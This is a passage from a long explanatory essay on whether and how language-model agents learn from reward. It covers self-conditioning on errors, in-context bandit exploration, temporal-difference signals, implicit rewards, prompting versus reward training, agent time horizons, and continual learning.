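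Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just an early error carried forward.

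To test whether the long context alone explained the decline, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Making a model bigger helped with long contexts but did not prevent self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

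Qwen3 models in thinking mode, by contrast, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning had trained them to write out their reasoning before answering. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reward training may make a model try to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in its context. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their earlier reasoning. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

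The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Models that the researchers only prompted to reason step by step still made more errors after a bad history, which suggests that writing out the steps isn't enough. But these models' earlier reasoning stayed in their context, and when the researchers removed it, the models stopped reasoning altogether. The result is good evidence that training that included reward fixed this weakness, but weaker evidence that the reward itself did. Either way, the models received no reward during the test.

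Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, none of the larger models tested, including DeepSeek-V3, could reliably add more than six numbers at once. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, could add over 100. Of the models available in 2025, GPT-5 added the most, 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 432. Taking a majority vote among many quick answers helped only a little, so the models seemed to need to work through the steps in order.

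Adding up numbers is much simpler than running a shop and doesn't require deciding what to do next. To see whether real agents have the same trouble, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates are rough, and an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons, such as not knowing what else to try.

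Telling the Gemma3 models to check their earlier answers helped at first, but the checking used up their context and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved with the same instruction, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because it then saw fewer of its own errors. That is safe in this task because the last total contains everything the model needs, but an assistant running a shop would also lose information it still needed, such as what it had promised its suppliers.

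## Do prompted language models learn from reward within a conversation?

A context full of errors can make a model less accurate, but a record of past attempts might help it if the record also showed how well each attempt went. The model could then learn from rewards without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. Sutton told Patel that a language model wouldn't adjust in response to an unexpected reply. If in-context reinforcement learning works well, he is wrong about what happens within a conversation, although the learning is lost with the context unless the agent keeps notes.

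As a simple test, suppose the shop assistant can make each customer one of two offers. Offer A persuades 60% of customers and offer B persuades 40%, but the assistant doesn't know this. Its prompt shows that the first customer refused offer A and the second accepted offer B, and it must choose an offer for the third.

Offer B has the better record, so an assistant that always makes the offer with the best average so far will never go back to A. A's average stays at 0, and B's can't fall to 0 because B already has one sale. This unlucky start has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and when it happens, the shop loses about 20 sales over 100 customers. To avoid this, the assistant has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse to learn more about it.

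Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine. One standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, gives a bonus to options that the agent has rarely tried:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the agent has chosen this option. If B has sold to 8 of 20 customers and A has failed on its only try, B scores 0.40 + 0.55 = 0.95 and A scores 0 + 2.47 = 2.47. Under this rule, the agent therefore tries A again.

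### Models that stop exploring

Early tests found that language models often tried an option a few times and then never went back to it. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a choice of buttons. In the main version, a program the researchers had written made one of five buttons pay out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of its 500-choice runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 chose the best button only a handful of times and then never again.

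The only combination of model and prompt that worked reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's average payout in place of the raw history. GPT-4 failed without the summary, so outside software was doing part of the learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that such summaries are harder to produce in complicated settings. For example, a shop assistant may meet each combination of customer and offer only once or twice, so there is little to average.

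*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes in three of Google's Gemma 2 models. Given ten buttons and 50 choices, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones 6.5. When they didn't write out their reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its context, even if that button gave low rewards. The largest model mostly lacked this tendency, which the researchers think comes from training on text.

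When asked to work through the UCB rule in writing before each choice, the largest model identified the right button 87% of the time. But in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. A model may therefore work out the right choice in its reasoning and still not act on it.

Training with reward helped only partly. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, with the buttons' payouts as the reward. After training, the smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. It also copied the most frequent button less often, though it still did so when that button had appeared many times. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

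Other remedies did at least as well. The largest model nearly matched the UCB rule without further training when software made it try every button once at the start. The smallest model performed about as well as the rule after learning to imitate records of the rule in use. Imitation taught this model to explore because mathematicians had already found a good way to explore among ten buttons, but nobody has an equally good rule for running a shop.

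### Learning from scored attempts

Models can also do better with feedback on their own answers. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested models on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Software checked each answer against the correct category and told the model only whether it was right. As the record of answers and feedback grew, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on separate test questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Without the feedback, or with it reversed, the models hardly improved.

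However, the method worked best when the software deleted every failed attempt and showed the model a random selection of its successes. Models shown a complete record of successes and failures didn't learn effectively. When shown only successes, the model mostly imitated its own correct answers, which it had first found partly by luck. This is still learning from reward, since nobody gave it the answers, but the software selected which attempts it learned from. The models in this study answered without written reasoning, and Monea and colleagues suggest that reasoning might let them learn from mistakes too.

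In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) kept failed attempts in the prompt and gave the model numerical rewards. One test was the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, a solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. GPT-4.1 attempted each problem 50 times. After each attempt, the same model used a different prompt to score every step from 0 to 3, based on how likely the remaining numbers were to make 24. The prompt for the next attempt contained all earlier attempts and their scores.

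GPT-4.1 generated its own rewards in this test, and each one also worked as a value estimate. With these rewards, it solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% using independent attempts and 47% when it revised its answers using its own written criticism. The prompt told it to try something new on every second attempt, but it still solved 84% when it could decide when to do so. Variety alone didn't explain the improvement, because results were much worse when the prompt asked for a different answer each time and the model received no scores.

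Even so, a model that scores itself can only draw on what it already contains. So Song and colleagues also asked a model to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording the model had reproduced. The model's scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while other methods soon stopped improving. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so the rewards must have given it new information.

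The method also outperformed the alternatives in ScienceWorld, where the simulated environment supplied the rewards. The results in mathematics were mixed, although the paper describes them as consistently better. For example, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode solved 80% of a set of AIME problems with this method and 83% with written self-criticism. All these gains came from repeated attempts at the same problem, but a shop assistant can rarely try the same problem again. The bank-question experiment is closer to the assistant's situation because every question was new.

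### What newer models do

Two studies from 2026 suggest that newer models explore better but still have some of the same weaknesses. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested whether the options' names mattered. The three options paid an average of 75, 50 and 25 points, and the prompt summarised the average payout of each. The table shows how much the models lost in a version without random variation, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

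| Chooser | Options with random names | Worst option named "Highest" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| UCB rule | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, two of the three models did about as well as the UCB rule. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo did very badly, although trying each option once would have revealed the best one. Gemini was much harder to mislead, but it also lost more than usual when the options were clothes with misleading descriptions.

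The models also explored much more when every payout was 100 points lower (−25, −50 and −75), which doesn't change which option is best or by how much. Austin and colleagues suggest that models' responses to a reward depend on how it compares with the scale typical of their training text, so they can treat 25 points as good enough and stop searching.

Such expectations can also help. When the best option was named "Highest", every model lost about as much as the UCB rule or less. Names in the real world often carry information, and an assistant that understands them can skip some expensive experiments, though it may also keep ordering from a poor supplier with an impressive name.

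*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. Each of four buttons showed red or green when pressed. One showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the unusual button. People and GPT-5 mini, one of the best models, were both right about 61% of the time. Perfect play would have achieved 67.8%.

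Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced their losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. This suggests that longer reasoning helps a model interpret its results more than it helps the model decide what to try next. Several models drew conclusions as well as people did, but none chose presses as well. The presses earned no reward, so this experiment doesn't test learning from reward.

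### A prediction error inside Llama

None of these tests shows whether a model predicts reward when it chooses. The shop assistant might internally estimate what each offer will bring in, and that estimate might or might not affect its choice. It might also produce an estimate only when asked, in which case the number may have nothing to do with how it chooses. Gemma's written calculations show that a model can produce the right numbers and then choose something else.

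In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal estimate in Llama 3 70B while it played a game with two choices per round. The first choice, left or right, led to an apple or an orange and earned nothing. The second, also left or right, earned points, such as 9 for turning right at the apple. To make the first choice well, Llama had to consider the points it could earn from the second. The researchers set the points. They also made the first seven rounds random so that Llama didn't have to do all the exploring itself.

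Llama did much better than chance over 30 rounds, while a smaller version with 8 billion weights did not. Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that stores a value for each action in each situation, fitted Llama's choices better than a similar method that ignored future points.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that describes Llama's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared each feature with the temporal-difference errors that a Q-learning program would have made in the same rounds. The best-matching feature was in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers and had a correlation of 0.58 with those errors. Its activity jumped when Llama received unexpected points or reached an unexpected fruit.

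Such a match could be a coincidence, because the researchers searched through thousands of features. They therefore switched the feature off before each choice. This lowered Llama's score and made its choices less like those of Q-learning. Switching off the feature least related to the errors didn't make its choices less like Q-learning's. This is good evidence that Llama used the signal to choose.

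In a second task, Llama read the moves and rewards of a Q-learning program in a small grid and predicted its next moves. Switching off four matching features made these predictions much less accurate. In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a long list of words from a random walk through a network in which each word had four neighbours. It again had features that resembled temporal-difference errors, this time in predicting which words would come up later. The best possible accuracy at predicting the next word was 25%, and switching off one of these features reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

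The third result helps explain the first. Demircan and colleagues describe Llama as trained only to predict text, and suggest that temporal-difference learning may help it do so by letting it build a more general picture of a task. If so, a model can acquire temporal-difference learning without being trained on reward, and finding a temporal-difference signal in a model doesn't show that the model is pursuing reward.

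This game provides only limited evidence about how an agent would learn while running a shop. A correlation of 0.58 means the feature accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors (0.58² ≈ 0.34). The researchers studied one large model and trained a separate set of autoencoders for each task, so they couldn't look for the same signal in ordinary agent work. The game also gave points at the end of every short round, whereas a shop assistant may have to connect a complaint with a decision it made weeks earlier. The experiment doesn't show that Llama could produce a useful error signal after such a delay.

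### Reading a reward from a model's probabilities

A stronger claim is that a language model contains a reward function even when its prompt never mentions rewards. One argument for this comes from preference training. Suppose a developer trains a model to earn a high reward r and penalises it for moving away from the original model, π₀. The best possible solution gives answer y to prompt x the probability

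π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so anyone with both models can compare two answers without knowing that term. Suppose training raises the probability of offering a refund from 20% to 40% and lowers the probability of making an excuse from 20% to 5%. With β at 1, the implicit rewards are 0.69 and −1.39, excluding the shared term. DPO, the method used in Self-Rewarding Language Models, relies on this relationship to train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It assumes that the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in reward. Here the difference is 2.08, which corresponds to an 89% chance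 that a person prefers the refund.

The formula recovers the reward exactly only if training has reached the best possible solution. The recovered reward may also be less accurate for new answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that how much training on one answer changes the implicit reward of another depends on the exact tokens in each. Training might therefore raise the score of "we will refund you" much more than the score of "you will get your money back".

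The other argument applies even to a base model. *LC-ERD* (2026) outlines how to derive an "endogenous" reward from next-token training. The derivation treats the raw score that a model gives each possible next token as Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from adding token a to the text s and then continuing. The reward for that token alone is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

where s′ is the text with the token added, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there, calculated from the scores of all the possible next tokens as V = ln Σ exp(Q). Subtracting the value of what is still to come leaves the reward for the current token.

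The crucial assumption is that people write as if they were choosing text by its total reward, with the probability of a text rising exponentially with that reward. If so, whatever people usually write must be good. When later rewards are not discounted, the rewards for a whole answer add up to the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Using these rewards is therefore essentially the same as rewarding confidence, so it too can reinforce a common mistake.

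Researchers can also change the training to recover a reward more deliberately. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) used inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of behaviour. They added a temporal-difference term to ordinary imitation so that the model learned from whole sequences instead of one token at a time. Their analysis suggested that the extracted rewards could make later training more robust. These rewards still come from what people wrote rather than from what happened afterwards.

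The endogenous reward of the shop assistant's order measures how likely the model was to place it. A prompt that asks for profit raises the reward of orders that a profit-seeking shopkeeper would place, because it makes those orders more likely. If one of them then loses money, its reward stays the same. The loss can affect the rewards of later orders only if it appears in the context and the model learns from it.

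## How do prompted agents compare with agents trained by reward?

Researchers can measure how much reward training improves a language model's work, whether or not the model contains something like a reward. A fair test would compare three versions of the same pre-trained network: the base model with a prompt, the model with the same prompt after general reward training, and the model after reward training on the task itself. The difference between the first two would measure how much reward training improves general ability, and the difference between the last two would measure how much it adds on that task. Researchers would also need a version that had learned the task by imitation, to check whether a gain came from the reward or just from seeing the task. Every version would need the same tools and the same limits on attempts and turns.

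Published studies seldom include all of these, partly because a base model often gives badly formatted or nonsensical answers, which makes it a poor agent. Researchers tend to start from a model that already follows instructions, and they call it the "base model" because their own training starts there. For example, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains over five "base models", but only one, Qwen2.5-7B, appears to be a base model in the strict sense. Another is a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek's reward-trained R1.

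Headline results can also combine the effects of several stages of training, or compare a small trained model with a larger prompted one from another company. Finding out what the reward contributed requires knowing what each model had learned beforehand.

### Training on the task itself

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemma3-12B to use websites and tested it on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark whose tasks include managing an online shop and finding places on a map. The model's success rate rose from 6.4% to 30.9% after it learned from demonstrations, then to 43.0% after reward training on these tasks, so about two-thirds of the gain came from imitation. Google also used rewards to train the chat version of Gemma 3, so the model may already have had some reward training when it scored 6.4%.

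The reward training, called MiRA, added the other 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, divided each task into milestones, such as opening the right page, and checked which ones the agent had reached. From these checks, a critic learned to estimate the agent's progress P on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for each step was

r′ = r + 0.3 × [P(next state) − P(current state)]

where r is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A step that raises the estimated progress from 0.33 to 0.66 earns about 0.1, long before the task is finished. Without this addition, reward training levelled off at about 35%. Most of the benefit of reward therefore depended on intermediate rewards, which came from a stronger model and not from the agent's own judgement.

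Prompting could also produce a large gain without changing a model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 23.0% of the tasks with an ordinary prompt and 32.1% when the software made it list milestones and check its progress as it worked. The trained Gemma still completed many more tasks, but it had practised on the same kinds of website.

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks. An agent had up to 12 hours to write code that reproduced a machine-learning paper, and another model marked the code out of 100. The researchers started with the base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base and fine-tuned it on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and search. They then trained it to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5 at this kind of work, and finally used reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and six hours.

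| Task | Starting model | Before task training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites (MiRA) | Gemma3-12B | 6.4 | 30.9 | 43.0 |
| Reproducing papers (KLong) | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, after general fine-tuning | 38.6 | 55.9 | 62.6 |
| Linked searches | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77 | 73 | 81 |

In KLong too, imitation contributed more than reward. Imitation also raised the agent's average number of turns from 115 to 733, so the model learned to persist by copying a more persistent model. Reward training improved the score on 14 of the 20 papers and lowered it on six. It had little effect on other tasks. On a benchmark of 500 software bugs, for instance, it raised the number the agent fixed from 304 to 314. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers only prompted, scored 69.8 on the papers, still higher than the model trained to imitate it.

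The last row of the table comes from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Its comparison is cleaner because imitation and reward training used the same 200 problems and started from the same model, whereas in the other two studies reward training came after imitation. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions. The test questions required linked searches; to find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find out who the director is. The table shows how many of 100 questions each version answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

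The reward-trained model solved five questions that the starting model never solved, and missed one that the starting model did solve. If the two were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between reward training and imitation is stronger. The reward-trained model solved nine questions that the imitator didn't, while the imitator solved one that the reward-trained model didn't, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the imitator's demonstrations were constructed from notes that marked the relevant paragraphs. Demonstrations from a skilled searcher, including some wrong turns, might have taught it more.

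Reward training can also produce large gains without an imitation stage. In Wei and colleagues' command-line tests, it more than doubled Qwen3.5-4B's score. But that model, too, could follow instructions and use tools before this training.

### Can the original model catch up?

Reward training may mainly make a model more consistent at things it can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by allowing models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

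pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reward training, it solves seven of them 80% of the time but never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average success rate from 5% to 56%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves almost all the problems, while the trained model solves only 70%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Their mathematics experiments started from true base models, so they are one of the few direct comparisons between pre-training alone and pre-training plus reward. The reward-trained models did better with a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points after 128 attempts.

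Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful answers to the school mathematics questions it found hardest, and for 24 out of 25 questions, at least one answer contained sound reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible. However, the starting models in the programming experiments had already been fine-tuned. The researchers conclude that current reward training makes good solutions more likely but doesn't add fundamentally new ones. They found that learning from a stronger model's solutions could extend what a model could solve.

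A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can do this by running 128 versions of a program against a test suite, but a shop assistant can't make a supplier 128 different offers and keep the one that worked out best. For an agent acting in the world, raising the chance of success on the first attempt is most of what matters, even if the agent already had the underlying ability.

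Other evidence suggests that the limit is specific to one way of training. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails, so it can't easily teach a model to solve problems beyond its present reach. Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find where that reach ended. They showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit, continued with GRPO, and repeated the process three times. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied the new ideas, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding about stronger models, and reward then made the new solutions more reliable.

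For agents that use tools, reward training may expand the range of problems a model can solve, without a teacher. On Zhai and colleagues' tasks, which required linked searches, the reward-trained agent did about as well as the starting model when each had only one or a few attempts, but its lead grew with more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. The improvement in Zhai and colleagues' agent came mostly from how it used what it found, and less from what it searched for. More attempts can't make up for poor use of search results if the model makes the same kind of mistake each time.

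### Better recovery, not better steps

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after GRPO on four kinds of task, including database queries and programming over several turns. The trained models did better however many attempts both versions had. But when the researchers allowed fewer turns per attempt, the lead shrank, and on some tasks the original models did better.

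They then put both versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations and scored the next action each one took. One task was FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, where a computer can calculate the exact value of every move. The other was programming, where a program's score was the share of its tests that it passed.

| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model's next action was better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
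| The same, just after an inserted mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Eventual success after a mistake, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Eventual success after a mistake, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model was no better, and perhaps slightly worse, at choosing an ordinary next step, but it was much better at recovering. During training on the programming task, the reward for the whole attempt rose while the average quality of individual steps fell.

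This fits the earlier point that a model benefits from practising in situations its own mistakes have created. An expert's corrections could provide the same practice, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit comes from reward itself. But it helps explain why reward matters more over a long task than in a single answer.

The original model also gave the trained model's actions only slightly lower probabilities than it gave its own. Over a whole successful run, however, these small differences added up, making the run vastly more likely under the trained model. The original model would almost never write that exact sequence, although it might still succeed with different wording.

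A shop assistant trained this way might get better at correcting a wrong price but not at avoiding a payment to a fraudster. To reduce this weakness, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed during training. This improved results under both tight and generous limits and reduced the decline in individual steps. Exact rewards for each step also helped in FrozenLake, but they are rarely available for real work.

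### Better answers from the same weights

If a base model already contains good solutions, a better way of drawing answers from it might replace training. Karan and Du proposed one, called power sampling, in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). It raises each complete answer's probability to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes likely answers much more likely.

The method differs from the usual practice of making each token less random because, in effect, it takes account of where a first step leads. Suppose a model begins an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it has only one, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Raising the probabilities of the first choice to the fourth power and rescaling them makes the model begin with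 A 84% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete answers makes it choose B more than 99% of the time, because B leads to the most likely answer.

A computer can't list every possible answer, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and tends to keep versions to which the model assigns a higher probability. Karan and Du report that, when given a single attempt, this method matched and sometimes beat a leading form of reward training, without any training or outside signal. The original procedure is slow, but *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that is more than ten times faster.

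*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that power sampling has the same target distribution as reinforcement learning with a self-generated reward, the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer. This follows from the formula for preference training in the previous section. With r = ln π₀ and β = 1/3, the factor exp(r/β) becomes π₀³, and multiplying it by π₀ gives π₀⁴.

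The method therefore avoids training but still scores answers, and it has the same weakness as confidence rewards. If the shop assistant gives the wrong price of $3.75 twice as often as the right price of $4.00, raising the probabilities to the power of 4 makes the wrong price 16 times as likely as the right one, assuming each answer can be written in only one way.

Later tests of power sampling were less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-8B scored 76.0% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling and 78.5% with power sampling, while the reward-trained version scored 89.3%. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling didn't recover the gain from reward training for either size of Qwen model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that power sampling outperformed making each choice of token less random only when the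 base model was already fairly well suited to the task.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also replaced the base model's choices with the reward-trained model's at a small fraction of positions. This raised the base model's score to 87.7%, close to that of full reward training. Pre-training therefore seems to supply nearly all of a good solution, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the few choices that reward training changed added about ten points, and sharpening the base model's own preferences didn't produce those choices.

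### Improving the prompt by trial and error

Another alternative is to improve the model's instructions without changing the model. *GEPA* (2025) describes a program that tries a prompt on some tasks, has a language model read the records and explain what went wrong, and uses the explanation to write a better prompt. If the shop assistant lost three sales because it promised drinks that were out of stock, the next prompt might tell it to check the stock first. Anthropic's staff did something similar by hand when they added a checking procedure in the second phase of Project Vend.

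Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. In one comparison GRPO used 24,000 attempts, and one thirty-fifth of that is fewer than 700. GEPA needs fewer attempts because a written diagnosis contains far more information than a single score. For example, a reward of 0 indicates only that a sale failed, but the record can show that the drink was out of stock.

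GEPA still needs a score, because it compares new prompts by how well they perform and keeps those that do best on at least some of the tasks. If "policy" covers the prompt as well as the weights, GEPA is also learning from reward. The result is good evidence that an agent can benefit from trial and error without changing its weights, but it doesn't show that an agent can improve without any measure of success. A prompt can also only draw on abilities the model already has.

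### When nobody states the goal

All these tasks come with a goal, but an agent working on its own for a long time may have to choose its own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes a Qwen3-4B agent that was prompted to be curious and could read and write files, keep notes between runs and set its own tasks.

The agent was good at following detailed instructions and solved the tasks it set itself, but it chose them badly. Over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs for checking square numbers, which are common exercises in the text that models learn from. It explored its files only if the prompt suggested doing so, and then it often reread the same ones. Sometimes it forgot to record a finished task and set itself the same task again. When a user asked for more variety, it adjusted its next task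 but didn't write the advice down, so the effect soon disappeared.

This was an informal study of one small model, and newer models might do much better. Nachkov and colleagues point out that the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks, and they propose teaching it to do so with methods such as GRPO. The website exploration study described earlier supports their proposal, since exploring helped those models only after training.

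ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to discover the goal and the rules by acting. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released them in March 2026, the best score by an AI model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

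*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from ARC Prize, reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. The difference suggests that an agent's success can depend heavily on how the harness handles the record of what the agent has seen and done. Neither score shows how much of the rapid progress since March came from better general ability and how much from practice on similar games.

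Astra played this well with fixed weights. This is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need to change its weights during use to pursue an unfamiliar goal, at least for tasks as long as these games. Astra still had to learn during use, but it could do so within its context.

The result isn't evidence that agents can be trained without reward. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, so Astra may have learned how to explore from earlier rewards. Similarly, AlphaZero can win at chess with frozen weights, but this doesn't mean it could have learned to play without finding out who won its training games. A base model would have to play about as well as Astra to show that reward is unnecessary in training.

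### How long current agents can work

The shop assistant has to work for a year, much longer than a game lasts. METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can handle. A model's 50% horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The first two figures in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the third from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the fourth from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

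| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure shows only that the model has reached the limit of what these tasks can measure. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

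A 16-hour horizon is still short compared with a year of running a shop. If the risk of failure were constant over time, a model with that horizon would complete a task that takes a person 40 hours about 18% of the time, and one that takes 160 hours about 0.1% of the time. But this estimate, like the earlier calculation of how small errors add up, ignores that an agent can recover from some mistakes, such as a bad order for the shop.

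The horizons can't show how much of the improvement came from reward training, because the models in the table also differ in size, pre-training and tools, and none of them is a base model. Like Astra, they had fixed weights during the tests, so they needed no continual learning to complete tasks that take a person hours. METR's tasks were too short to show whether a model with fixed weights would still work well after months in one shop.

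## What would an agent need in order to keep learning while in use?

An assistant with fixed weights might run a shop well for a day and still make the same mistake in December that it made in January. To learn from the mistake, it would need weights that can change, some sign of whether its decisions worked, a way to trace late results back to early decisions, and a reason to try new things. A model that only answers questions has almost none of these, but developers have already built several of them separately.

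### One long stream of experience

Silver and Sutton point out that most language-model systems have worked in short episodes. A user asks a question, the model answers, perhaps after using some tools, and little or nothing carries over to the next conversation. The model can therefore aim only at results that arrive before the episode ends. Silver and Sutton want each agent to have a single stream of actions and observations that lasts for months or years. An agent that teaches a language, for example, could follow one student for a year, notice which mistakes recur and change how it teaches.

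Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make a broader case for learning during use. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. They explained their plans in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, so they were promoting a business as well as a theory.

Supporters of learning while in use argue mainly from Sutton's big world hypothesis, that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. They point out that the world contains other agents, and that two equally complex agents can't fully model each other. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best ones fit the part of the world it is in. In an interview, Sutton used his own situation as an example. He cared what the investors in front of him were thinking, and he couldn't have learned that from training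 data prepared in advance.

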